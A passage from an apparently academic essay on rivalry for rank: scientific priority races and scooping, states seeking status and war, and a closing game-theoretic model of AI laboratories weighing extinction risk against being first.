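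The problem arises because the winner receives more than it adds. A team with a result of 5 improves on a rival's 4.9 by only 0.1, but receives 5. If winners received only their margin over the runner-up, the bold project would be worth 0.22 to the first team that chose it and 0.11 to the second, the same as its value to society, and only one team would give up 0.2 for it.

This argument works only if credit rises with the quality of the result. If being first brought the same credit however good the discovery was, a team would gain nothing from the bold project, because it would still win only half the time. The team would then not spend anything extra on the project, and society would get too little bold research.

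It also matters how rare the best results are. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that teams take too much risk if each project's density f satisfies

1 + x f′(x)/f(x) > 0,

which means that better results must not become rare too quickly. The projects in the example pass this test. A field in which a few breakthroughs dwarf everything else may not, and then the theorem doesn't say which way the error goes. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise found that the gap between the risks that firms and society prefer depends on skewness.

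### Whether competitors crowd together

Dasgupta and Maskin's other main result is that teams choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two teams use a popular approach that works 40 per cent of the time. They succeed or fail together, and each is equally likely to publish first, so each gets the credit 20 per cent of the time. An unusual approach works 20 per cent of the time, whether or not the popular one works. If one team switched to it, the chance that somebody would solve the problem would rise from 40 to 52 per cent. But the switching team's chance of credit would fall from 20 to 16 per cent, while its rival's would rise to 36 per cent.

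So neither team switches. Society would benefit if a team tried any unusual approach that had some chance of working and cost no more than the popular one, but the team itself would benefit only if that chance were above 25 per cent.

Merton documented many cases in which scientists made the same discovery independently. Dasgupta and Maskin claim that such coincidences happen too often. They recognise that the cases do not in themselves prove that effort was wasted, because it makes sense to back several teams when any one of them may fail.

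Philosophers of science have defended the priority rule for almost the opposite reason. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that scientists who want credit may divide themselves among approaches better than scientists who all follow the best-supported one. Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that rewarding only the first finder allocates effort better than rewarding everyone who reaches the goal, because a second discovery of the same thing adds almost nothing.

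An example with ten scientists shows the strength of this defence. Each can choose between two approaches, exactly one of which will work. The first has a 90 per cent chance of being the right one. If n people work on the right approach, they solve the problem in 20/n years. If all ten only wanted to be on the right approach, they would all choose the first, and one time in ten they would all fail.

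If the ten researchers each want to be first, each has only a 9 per cent chance when all of them take the first approach. One of them can raise that to 10 per cent by working alone on the second. The other nine then have a 10 per cent chance each as well, and nobody else wants to move.

The desire for credit has led one person to try the neglected approach, but the problem would be solved sooner if two more people switched to it. Solving it takes four years on average with nine people on the first approach and one on the second, but would take 3.2 years with seven and three.

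Kitcher and Strevens can therefore be right that credit spreads scientists out, while Dasgupta and Maskin are right that it doesn't spread them far enough. The philosophers compare competition for credit with other motives or other ways of rewarding scientists, whereas the economists compare it with the best possible allocation.

More competitors can also lead to a wider variety of approaches. If ten teams instead of two used the popular approach in the earlier example, each would get the credit 4 per cent of the time, so one of them would gain by switching to an unusual approach that had more than about a 6 per cent chance of working. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion about firms. In its model, more intense competition leads firms to develop a wider variety of projects and reduces duplication.

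### What second place is worth

These arguments mostly treat the race as winner-takes-all. Hill and Stein tested that assumption in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Two teams that work out the shape of the same protein have made nearly the same discovery, which is rarely true of two economics papers.

Scientists in this field upload their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, at about the time they submit a paper. The archive keeps the results secret until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted two projects as a race if both teams had uploaded the same structure, or closely related ones, before either team's results became public. The losing team had therefore finished its work without seeing the winner's, and would probably have been first if the winner had not existed. Hill and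 Stein found 1,611 races, involving about 5 per cent of the 67,297 projects in their data from 1999 to 2017.

They then compared winners and losers of the same race. The outcomes were not entirely random, since 28 per cent of winners and 22 per cent of losers came from universities ranked in the top 50. But the teams' past records predicted only about a 6 per cent difference in citations, and controlling for such characteristics hardly changed the results.

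| Outcome | Winners | Effect of losing the race |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 88% | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32% | 6 points lower |
| Citations within five years | 29 on average | 21% fewer |
| Among the most-cited tenth of papers | 15% | 3.6 points lower |

The scooped paper still gets about 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, far more than a winner-takes-all model assumes. Most of the penalty comes from journal editors and reviewers, who are reluctant to accept a scooped paper. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped paper had 16 per cent fewer citations, but only 4 per cent fewer after Hill and Stein controlled for the journal.

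Reputation also affects who gets the credit. A well-known laboratory that beats an obscure one receives 65 per cent of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beats a well-known one receives only 46 per cent.

Being scooped also reduced citations to scientists' other new work, by 20 per cent over the next five years. Those who had been publishing for seven years or less received 34 per cent fewer citations and were 12 per cent less likely to publish anything further in the life sciences. The estimates after ten years were smaller and imprecise.

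Giving the second team this much credit changes the earlier calculation about bold projects. Suppose the two teams split the credit for the better result 56 to 44, as they split citations. The first team to choose the bold project now gains only 0.13 before costs, less than society's gain of 0.22. If the project costs an extra 0.2, both teams stay cautious, although society would gain if one of them were bold. In this example, the first team has too strong a reason to be bold only if the winner gets more than five-sixths of the credit, so a moderate penalty for coming second is not enough to make scientists take too much risk. Other rewards, especially prizes and jobs, may be split less evenly than citations, so the winner's real share could still exceed five-sixths.

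Scientists overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the penalty for it. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine they had just submitted a paper. On average, they put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27 per cent and expected a scooped paper to lose 59 per cent of its citations. The figures in the data were 3 per cent and 21 per cent. Only 9 per cent of the scientists invited to take part replied, and those worried about being scooped may have been more likely to do so.

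### Rushing to publish

A bold project can fail even when a scientist works carefully. Haste brings a different risk, that of making mistakes, but a careless paper may still establish priority and bring its author credit. Darwin complained that the custom of attaching the first describer's name to a species put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model a scientist who chooses how long to work on a project before publishing. She picks the time m that maximises

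e^(−rm) P Q(m)[πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂].

Here P is the project's potential importance, r is the rate at which she discounts later rewards, and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises with time, but more and more slowly. The probability that she finishes first is π, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of credit for first and second place. Working longer raises Q but lowers π if she might have a rival.

P multiplies the whole expression, so a more important project would not make her rush more if the chance of a rival stayed the same. But important projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush most on the most important questions.

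A scientist's beliefs about rivals can easily determine whether she publishes now or keeps working. Suppose three more months of work would increase the credit for a paper by 10 per cent, whether or not somebody publishes first. If the chance of being scooped in that time is 3 per cent and the penalty is 21 per cent, waiting raises her expected credit by about 9 per cent. If she believes the survey's figures, a 27 per cent chance and a 59 per cent penalty, waiting appears to lower it by about 8 per cent, so she publishes now.

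To test the model, Hill and Stein used 20,434 newly discovered structures from the Protein Data Bank. They combined three measures of quality: the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the proposed structure fitted data the scientists had set aside, and how many of its bond angles were implausible. They estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts available before anyone had solved it, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein.

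Structures with high potential (the 90th percentile) were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than structures with low potential (the 10th percentile), from a base of around 6 per cent. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Controlling for the size and complexity of the structure, in case important proteins are harder to solve, barely changed the quality gap. Among projects led by the same scientist, the gap was smaller but still about half a standard deviation, and the difference in time was no longer statistically significant. The time measure also starts only when the scientists collect their X-ray data, so it leaves out the months they may have spent growing crystals.

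Better evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, whose publicly funded task is to solve a wide variety of proteins. They publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they have less reason to worry about priority. Potential and quality were less closely related in their work. This suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the poor quality of important structures, because it should affect these groups just as much. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment across several fields that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they expected more competition.

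Later teams eventually make up most of the lost quality, but usually only by repeating the experiment, which costs about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that competition had made worse, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if they allow for a wider range of costs per experiment. They assume that, without a race, other scientists would work much as the structural-genomics groups do. These groups may differ from university laboratories in other ways, so the total is much less certain than the finding that competition lowers quality.

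Some journals now give scooped authors a grace period in which they can still submit. In Hill and Stein's model this raises θ₂, which reduces the incentive to rush.

### Why careers can make scientists cautious

A scientist who hurries usually has something to publish, but one whose bold project fails may have nothing after several years' work. A scientist who needs regular papers to keep her grant therefore has good reason to choose a safer question, even if a breakthrough would bring her great credit. Similarly, in the contests described earlier, people become careful when nearly everyone gets a prize and the main danger is coming last.

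In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared life scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The Hughes Institute, a private funder, tolerates early failure and lets scientists change direction. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles, specified what recipients should produce, and were harder to renew after a failure. The Hughes scientists produced many more highly cited papers after their appointment. They also produced more papers that did worse than anything they had published before, and moved into newer topics, as people do when they take more risk.

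The Hughes Institute does not choose scientists at random, and even among scientists matched on past achievements, it may pick those who were about to become more adventurous. Its money and prestige may also have helped them. But both groups worked under the same priority rule, so the rule alone does not determine how bold scientists are, and their ability to withstand failure seems to matter at least as much.

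The priority rule therefore encourages haste more reliably than it encourages bold projects. The two also harm different people. When a bold project fails, the scientist loses years of work and perhaps her career, and her funder loses its money, but if it succeeds everyone can use the result. When a scientist rushes, she gets the credit while other people use a worse result or pay to improve it. In structural biology, users can at least see the problem, because the Protein Data Bank publishes quality measures for every structure, and another team can repeat the work.

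## States that seek status and the risk of war

A state that wants to be a great power needs other states to treat it as one, just as a scientist needs colleagues to credit her with a discovery. To win this recognition, governments have built battleships and Moon rockets, and some have threatened war over territory they had little use for.

### What status means for a state

A state's status is its standing in the eyes of other states. Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, quotes Deborah Larson and colleagues' definition of status as "collective beliefs about a given state's ranking on valued attributes". Those attributes might include military strength, wealth or a democratic constitution. Status differs from power in that a secret weapon could make a state more powerful without raising its status. It also differs from reputation, which Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) use to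 mean beliefs about a state's traits or behaviour, such as whether it carries out its threats.

MacDonald's *The Status of Status in World Politics* describes a disagreement among scholars over whether status is a place in a ranking or membership of a club, such as the great powers. Joining a club can matter far more than any other rise in status, much like crossing the boundary between social classes in Friedman and Savage's account. A ranking also does not show how far apart states are. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were close in status and far ahead of the third-ranked state.

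A state has a status deficit if it receives less recognition than it believes it deserves. Its leaders may mind this because they value status itself or because they want the benefits it brings. *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (Wohlforth 2009) starts from the claim that people care about relative status even when it brings them nothing else. But other governments also consult a high-status state, give way to it in disputes and may hesitate to attack it. A taste for rank is harder to distinguish from a reward for rank here than in the laboratory, because no experimenter can raise a country's rank without also giving it these benefits.

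### When a wish for status leads to conflict

Wohlforth expects conflict when it is unclear which state ranks higher. Suppose four powers have strengths of 26, 25, 25 and 24. A war that added 2 to the weakest would put it level with the strongest. If the strengths were 70, 10, 10 and 10, the same gain would leave any of the weaker three far from first place, and everyone would know that in advance. Wohlforth therefore predicts more wars over status when several great powers are closely matched than when one dominates. The argument resembles Ray and Robson's account of a nearly equal society, in which a small win lifts someone past many others.

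Jonathan Renshon starts instead from the status deficit in *Status Deficits and War* (2016) and the book *Fighting for Status* (2017). He argues that governments revise their beliefs about a state's standing only occasionally, after public, dramatic events that are hard to misread, such as wars. A government dissatisfied with its state's standing may therefore start a war deliberately to change other governments' beliefs. Earlier writers had mostly attributed such wars to frustration.

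This differs somewhat from the gambling that Robson described. What a state thinks it deserves acts as a reference point, so the theory is closer to reference dependence than to a taste for rank. Renshon also expects dissatisfied states to attack weaker ones whose status is similar to or higher than their own. The attacker will probably win such a war but might suffer a disastrous defeat, so the bet is negatively skewed. A risk-averse government could accept it if the likely gain in status were large enough.

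Joslyn Barnhart gives more weight to emotion. She argues that states are especially likely to compete for status after a public humiliation, which provokes anger. Her articles on this are summarised in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Renshon's book. One of them concerns aggression against third parties. When a humiliated state attacks a country that had no part in its humiliation, it may want to restore its standing, and is not simply taking revenge.

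Conflict is only one way to gain status. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, who draw on the psychology of group identity, argue that a state can also copy the practices of the states it wants to join or try to excel in a different field. In *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003), they interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's "new thinking" in foreign policy as an attempt to excel in a different field. The Soviet Union could not match the West economically, but it could hope to lead the world towards disarmament and cooperation. With several rankings instead of one, more states can be near the top of a ranking they value.

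Other states could also try to prevent conflict by granting the recognition a dissatisfied state wants. According to *The Status of Status in World Politics*, Michelle Murray argues that refusing a rising power's claims is the main cause of spirals of competition and conflict. But *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* treats a claim to status as a claim to rights that only some states have, and those rights can conflict with other states' interests. It also suggests that governments may refuse recognition because it would undermine ideas that support their domestic order, and illustrates the argument with America's denial of equal status to Japan before the Second World War.

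### Measuring status by counting ambassadors

Researchers can't observe collective beliefs directly, so they have usually measured a state's status by counting the diplomats it receives. Renshon improved on this by giving more weight to diplomats from high-status states, using PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages.

For example, suppose five states exchange ambassadors, and the strongest, G, sends only one, to A. A and B each send ambassadors to C, D and G, while C and D each send them to B and G. A receives only one ambassador, fewer than any other state, so a simple count ranks it last. In a basic version of PageRank, each state divides its own score equally among the states to which it sends ambassadors, so A receives all of G's score. A and G tie for first place, each with twice the score of any other state. If G sent ambassadors to all four, A would rank last.

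Renshon then used the pattern of diplomatic ties to sort states into communities of peers. He compared each state's rank in material capabilities with its rank in status. A state that is third in its community for capabilities and seventh for status has a deficit of four places. His data cover large and small states from 1817 onwards.

States with larger status deficits were significantly more likely to start wars and militarised disputes, a category that includes threats and displays of force. Deficits within a state's own community predicted conflict better than deficits in the worldwide ranking. Starting a conflict was associated with higher status five and ten years later, and winning added only moderately to the gain. Barnhart points out that this result may overstate the benefit of merely starting a conflict, since dissatisfied states seem to choose fights they can easily win.

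The results are less clear for major powers. Local deficits had no apparent effect on whether they started disputes, although Renshon found some effect when he compared major powers only with one another. Robert Trager, another contributor to the roundtable, notes that deficits had no effect on conflict before the First World War but a robust effect in each later period. This is odd because historians usually think governments cared most about status in the earlier period.

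Trager also questions the measure. For 1817, it ranks Bavaria first and England fifth, although England had been one of the dominant powers at the Congress of Vienna two years earlier and Bavaria had barely taken part. It ranks Prussia only fifth among the German states and compares it only with them, although Prussia also competed with the great powers. Renshon accepts that his method can place a state in only one community a year. The method therefore misses states that want to join a community that has not accepted them, which are the cases where a status deficit should matter.

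The effect of a status deficit would be hard to isolate even with a perfect measure of status. Suppose a state rises from tenth to fifth in capabilities while its diplomatic rank stays the same. Its deficit grows by five places, but it has also become better able to fight and more alarming to its rivals. Trager says Renshon's results do not show whether the deficit or the change in power leads to conflict. Renshon had warned in 2015 that a loss of trust could affect both diplomatic representation and the likelihood of war. If governments withdraw their ambassadors from a state they expect to fight, its measured status will fall before the war, but that fall will not have caused the war.

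The choice of targets is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose one state in a group of ten ranks second for power and eighth for status. Eight of the other nine are weaker than it is, and seven have higher status. If it chose an opponent at random, it would probably attack a weaker state with higher status, without any plan to exceed expectations.

Choi's newer article in the *Journal of Peace Research* addresses some of these problems by letting each state belong to several overlapping communities and looking at declines in status instead of deficits. Over nearly 200 years, states that were losing status in these communities were significantly more likely to start disputes. This approach deals with Trager's complaint about overlapping groups, but a state may also lose diplomatic ties because its relations with others are already deteriorating.

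Yu's (2025) master's thesis, *Remeasuring Status*, measures status by combining diplomatic recognition and prestige with material capabilities and membership of institutions. This may describe a country's overall standing better, but it would make a status deficit harder to detect, because counting material strength as part of status makes a strong country that others ignore appear less deprived than it feels. *Taking interaction seriously* makes the more basic objection that scholars who define status by collective beliefs neglect how two states establish it through their treatment of each other.

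### An experiment with officials

Experiments can at least separate cause from effect. In a 2015 study, Renshon recruited 77 people from a Harvard programme for senior officials, mostly American civil servants and military officers, and 64 similar adults from the Boston area. He randomly assigned each to write about a work situation in which they might lose status, one in which they might gain it, or an ordinary day.

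Each participant then received $10 in the form of 100 soldiers, and control of half an island. In each turn they could stop and keep the money they had left, or spend up to 15 soldiers trying to capture more territory. Anyone who captured the whole island would win $200, but the odds were so poor that nobody did. Each full turn left the participant in a worse position.

People who had written about losing status spent more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people with little power at work, the threat to status was associated with more spending on the losing war, while powerful people who faced the same threat spent less. Power made no detectable difference among those who had written about an ordinary day.

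Renshon presents this as strong evidence that fear of losing status impairs decisions, but the effect appeared only when he took power into account, and participants' power was not randomly assigned. The threat was also to their standing among colleagues, whereas his theory is about states. Nor does the result show that a desire for rank drove their decisions, since winning the island would not have improved anyone's position in the office. To explain the effect, he suggests that people may have valued status more after the threat, thought less clearly, or taken more risk because they felt they were losing.

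### Leaders who gamble to stay in office

A leader may also gamble on war without caring about the country's standing. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), George Downs and David Rocke studied leaders who know more about a war than the public does and whom the public can remove if it goes badly. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars. But a leader who already expects to lose office has little to lose from further defeats, and only a victory can keep him in power.

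Suppose a country is losing a war. Its leader can accept a poor settlement now and certainly lose office, or fight on with a 20 per cent chance of victory. The leader values staying in office at 100.

| Choice | Value to the country | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Settle now | −20 | 0 |
| Fight on and win (20%) | +30 | 100 |
| Fight on and lose (80%) | −60 | 0 |
| Fight on, average | −42 | 20 |

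The country should settle, but the leader fights on because he has limited liability: soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the losses. If a worse defeat would also send him to prison, a personal loss of 20, fighting on is still worth 4 to him. He settles only if that loss is above 25, or if a settlement would leave him with something worth more than 20, such as a comfortable exile.

Historians can tell whether a leader fought for his country's rank or to protect himself by asking whether exile would have tempted him, since it would not tempt a leader concerned with rank, and how secure he was before the war. The motives can also combine, because voters or generals may remove a leader for costing the country its standing.

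Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that Germany's rulers gambled in this way during the First World War. They expected to lose power whether they lost the war narrowly or badly, and raised their war aims even as their prospects worsened.

The same incentive could lead a government to start a war. Argentina's military rulers faced an economic crisis and public protest when they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, and many accounts attribute the invasion partly to their hope of staying in power. Britain had a different reason to keep the islands. In 1952 British officials had warned the cabinet that giving them up would cause "a loss of prestige wholly out of proportion to the saving in money".

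### Germany before 1914

Germany's foreign policy before the First World War is one of the strongest cases for the importance of status, but it also shows how difficult that importance is to prove. From 1897 Germany pursued *Weltpolitik*, or world policy. It was already a European great power with a fast-growing economy, and Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted it to become a world power alongside Britain and France.

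In 1905 France tried to tighten its hold on Morocco without consulting Germany. Germany had no interest in acquiring Morocco, yet it threatened war. The diplomat Friedrich von Holstein argued that Germany had to act "not for material reasons alone, but even more for the sake of prestige". At the 1906 conference, German leaders wanted above all to make the other powers take account of Germany. They provoked a second crisis in 1911 by sending a gunboat to Morocco. Neither crisis led to fighting, so Germany revealed little about its military strength, but Barnhart argues that it showed how much it would risk to be treated as a world power.

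Renshon interprets the German naval programme as a means of forcing Britain to give up status. There was also a strategic argument for the fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the programme, claimed that Britain would not risk war with a navy strong enough to do it serious damage.

Jack Levy accepts that status may have motivated *Weltpolitik*, but he takes its end as evidence that Germany would not fight for status. Germany could not seriously challenge Britain at sea, so in 1911–12 it abandoned the naval race, moved resources back to the army and temporarily improved relations with Britain.

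The strongest rival explanation for Germany's actions in 1914 is fear of future weakness. Russia was expanding its army and railways, and German generals expected it to be much harder to defeat within a few years. Suppose victory is worth 100 to Germany, defeat is worth nothing and any war costs 15. If Germany has a 60 per cent chance of winning now, fighting now is worth 45. If it waits until its chance has fallen to 40 per cent, Russia may be able to impose a settlement worth only 40. Germany then does better to fight at once, even if it has no interest in status and dislikes war.

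This explains the timing of Germany's decision better than status does. Germany had felt undervalued for years, but the military calculation made 1914 look like a better time for war than 1917. It explains less well why Russia refused to back down, since a country that expects to grow stronger should try to delay a war. On 24 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned the council of ministers that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would "have to take second place among the Powers".

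Renshon concludes that Russian leaders saw the conflict as mostly about status. Levy and William Mulligan disagree, arguing that Russia feared losing its reputation for resolve and its influence in the Balkans, which would have shifted the balance of power against it. In a report to the tsar the next day, Sazonov said little about status and warned that Austria might dominate the region.

The same minister gave different reasons on successive days, and both may have been sincere. If other states would have treated Russia as weak after a retreat, Russia had reason to fear losing status even if it cared only about security. The case for status as a motive is stronger in Morocco, where Germany had little else to gain. But Germany stopped short of war there, and the start of the First World War gives no clear example of a state that fought for status alone.

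### Fleets, rockets and other prestige projects

States can also compete for status by building things, as in the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose participants said openly that prestige was one of their aims. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into space in April 1961. Eight days later, President John F. Kennedy asked his vice-president for a space programme that promised dramatic results and in which the United States could win.

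The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised that the United States had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first. A landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviet Union's, so the Soviet lead would count for less. The United States was behind, with little chance of winning the current contest, and had found one that would finish later. It won in 1969, at a cost of about $25 billion. The risk fell mainly on taxpayers and astronauts, three of whom died in a fire during a ground test in 1967.

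Prestige was not the only motive for going to the Moon, since a state that can send people there can also build good missiles. It is also hard to separate prestige from security as a motive for building weapons. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced two nuclear-powered weapons that the United States could not match, a torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile. Barry O'Neill argues that they did not change the strategic situation, because neither country could stop the other from retaliating, and that their appeal was probably prestige. But Putin presented them as an answer to American missile defences, and a government might want such weapons if it feared that those defences would become much better.

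Smaller states can seek status in less demanding ways, such as mediating in other countries' conflicts. Hoffmann (2025) introduces a collection of studies that examine status-seeking as part of ordinary diplomacy and foreign policy and focus more on social relationships than on power.

A state's domestic politics may affect which of these options it chooses. *Political Polarization and Responses to Status Threats in Great Power Politics* (2026), a conference paper on American responses to decline, argues that great powers losing status may either reassert it or retaliate. Reassertion takes resources that a deeply divided country cannot easily raise, which leaves retaliation as the only feasible response. Apollo fits the claim that reassertion takes resources, since Congress had to fund it for eight years. But a comparison within one country cannot easily separate the effects of polarisation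 from those of other changes over the same period.

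## Would concern for rank justify a bet that could kill everyone?

A state that loses a war over status drops below the states that stayed out of it, and a founder who loses her savings drops below her old colleagues. Both are close to private ruin, a loss that falls on the gambler alone and leaves everyone else in place. Extinction is the extreme case of shared ruin, which falls on everyone at once. It fits awkwardly into a theory of rank because the loser does not end up at the bottom of the ranking when nobody is left to rank.

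Economists have begun to study such bets because advanced AI might make people much richer or kill them all. Their best-known model omits rank, but adding it takes only a little algebra.

### The threshold probability

Suppose a bet kills everyone with probability p and otherwise leaves the gambler with utility U_win. If she declines, she keeps U_now. Let extinction have a utility of 0. She accepts if (1 − p)U_win is greater than U_now, which means

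p < (U_win − U_now)/U_win.

The right-hand side is her threshold probability, the highest probability of ruin at which she still accepts the bet. It equals her gain from winning as a share of everything she would have if she won.

The earlier example with an equal start shows how much rank can matter. Utility is 2√c + s, everyone has 17/6 to consume, and one person takes a small chance of private ruin to get 1 per cent ahead of everyone else. If the ruin is shared instead, winning still raises her utility from 3.87 to 4.38, so her threshold is about 12 per cent. If she cared only about consumption, winning would raise her utility from 3.37 to 3.38, and her threshold would be about 0.5 per cent.

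In this example, shared ruin is worse than her being ruined alone only for other people. It is no worse for her, since someone who consumes nothing and ranks last also has a utility of 0.

Few people would accept a 12 per cent chance of death for these gains. The threshold is so high because being alive has almost no value in the example. Adding 50 to the utility of every outcome would change nobody's choice in a bet over money, but it would lower the threshold in a bet on extinction, because only survivors would receive the extra utility.

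| Extra value of being alive | Threshold without rank | Threshold with rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

In every row, concern for rank multiplies the threshold by between 24 and 31. But whether she accepts a risk of one in eight or one in a thousand depends on how much she values survival, which the theory of rank does not specify.

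The multiple also depends on the tie. If gambling has already spread out the others' consumption, as in Ray and Robson's equilibrium, consuming 1 per cent more moves her past very few people. If she places no extra value on being alive, her threshold is then 0.7 per cent instead of 12 per cent, hardly more than if she didn't care about rank.

### Two laboratories

A gambler with rivals must also consider whether they will bet. For example, two equally advanced laboratories might each be able to bet by releasing a powerful AI system before anyone knows whether it is safe. Each bet carries an independent 4 per cent chance of human extinction. If humanity survives, each laboratory receives 10 points plus points for rank: 1 for first place, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for second. A laboratory that bets ranks above one that doesn't.

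| | If the rival abstains | If the rival bets |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Bet | 10.56 | 9.68 |

A laboratory that bets alone has a 96 per cent chance of getting 11. Its expected payoff is 10.56, slightly more than the 10.5 it would get if both abstained. If its rival bets, a laboratory that abstains has a 96 per cent chance of getting 10, an expected payoff of 9.6. Betting too would get it 10.5 if everyone survives, but the chance of that falls to 92.2 per cent, so its expected payoff is 9.68. Betting is slightly better in both cases, so both laboratories bet. Each then has a lower expected payoff than if both had abstained, and the chance of extinction is 7.8 per cent.

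Together, the laboratories gain nothing by taking this risk, because their average rank cannot change. A laboratory that bets alone gains 0.06, while its rival loses 0.9. A little over half of that loss comes from lower rank and the rest from the chance of dying. Someone who cared equally about both laboratories would accept no risk of extinction for the sake of rank, though she might accept some for better medicine or higher incomes, which everyone can have at once. People outside the laboratories bear the same 4 per cent risk from each bet, even though they aren't competing for first place.

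More competitors make matters worse. With ten such laboratories, each still does better by betting, whatever the others do. If all ten bet, the chance of extinction is 34 per cent, and each laboratory's expected payoff is about 7.

If a type of system is either safe or deadly no matter who builds it, the second laboratory adds no danger by building it too. Joining a rival that has already bet is then worth 10.08, against 9.6 for abstaining. Joining is always better, even if the system has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. But neither laboratory would bet first if the risk were above 4.5 per cent. Between that level and certain death, neither would gain by changing course alone, whether both abstain or both bet, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do.

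The numbers in this example favour betting. If survival were worth 50 instead of 10, neither laboratory would accept a risk above 1 per cent, so a 4 per cent risk would deter both. But with survival still worth 10, a laboratory that was sure to finish second without the bet and first with it would accept a risk of up to 9.1 per cent, twice what it would accept if the two started level.

### Whether rank still matters

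Nobody has a rank after extinction, so the calculations include none. Treating the dead as tied at a rank of 1/2 would make little difference. It would raise the 12 per cent threshold to 13 per cent and leave the 1 per cent threshold almost unchanged.

A bigger assumption is that first place is worth as much to someone who might die for it as to someone playing for small stakes. In the experiments on finance professionals, a taste for rank worth one cent was enough to justify a fair gamble. That can be compared with the value of staying alive, which economists estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they value one life at $10 million. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses roughly this figure for a 40-year-old American.

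At that price, someone who would pay $1,000 to move from a tie to first place should accept about a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction for the same move. To accept a 4 per cent chance, she would have to value the move at about $400,000. The comparison is rough because people may demand much more money to accept one large risk than to accept many small ones, and it counts only her own death.

Valuing first place at $400,000 is absurd among six strangers in an experiment, but less so when first place means being the first to build a technology that might change the world. Some people spend more than that on a yacht. But people that rich would also pay more to stay alive. Jones points out that if utility is at least as curved as a logarithm, people who consume more value a year of life at a higher multiple of their consumption. A wealthy founder's threshold could therefore be lower than a poor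 person's, unless her desire for first place has grown with her fortune.

### Fame and descendants

Soldiers and explorers have risked death for glory, and a founder might do the same. Others could remember her if only she died, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. Hope of fame can therefore make her bolder only by adding to what she gets if everyone survives.

In the two-laboratory example, suppose being remembered as the first is worth an extra 1 to the person in charge. A lone win is then worth 12, and her threshold rises from 4.5 to 12.5 per cent. If she already has a reputation worth 5 that will outlast her, she has more to lose, and the threshold falls to 8.8 per cent. An unknown founder should therefore accept more risk than a celebrated one for the same fame.

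Concern for descendants usually has the opposite effect. If the survival of her children and grandchildren is worth another 10 to her, refusing the bet is worth 20.5 and taking it alone is worth 20.16. Her threshold falls to 2.4 per cent, and she refuses. She might also want her descendants to rank highly, which would make winning worth more, but only if first place can last for generations.

How far ahead a founder looks matters a great deal. Her own rank lasts for a lifetime, while extinction removes every later generation. Jones finds that the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people discount the future less, provided that AI brings wealth but does not make people live longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher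 risk.

### Losses that everyone shares

A disaster that people survive is different from one that kills everyone, because a ranking still exists afterwards. If everyone shares the loss, a gambler who cares about rank at least keeps her place.

Return to the person who can gain 1 per cent and first place, and suppose that the bad outcome halves consumption instead of killing anyone. If the loss is hers alone, she falls to last place and loses 1.49 in utility. If everyone's consumption halves, they all still tie, and she loses only 0.99. With U_loss as the utility of the bad outcome, her threshold is

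(U_win − U_now)/(U_win − U_loss),

which is 26 per cent for the private loss and 34 per cent for the shared one. She is more willing to risk a crash that hurts everybody, even though it does far more harm.

This is consistent with Roussanov's conclusion that people who want to get ahead prefer risks they do not share, because the shared risks in his model bring shared gains as well as shared losses. The bet here combines a private gain with a shared loss, and someone who wants rank would prefer that combination to either a wholly private bet or a wholly shared one.

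There is little evidence on whether people mind losses less when others share them. In one insurance experiment, people were willing to pay more for cover when each person's loss was independent than when losses struck everyone together. Another experiment found a difference in the same direction when people learned about one another's losses, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Evolution may have pushed human tastes the other way. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, asks which attitude to risk would leave the most descendants when the environment varies at random. Suppose the members of a type of animal each have three offspring or none, with equal chances. If their luck is independent, the type grows by half in each generation on average. If they all succeed or fail together, the first bad year wipes it out. Natural selection therefore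 favours more aversion to shared risks than to private ones. People who inherited such an aversion would be especially wary of extinction, whatever they felt about rank.

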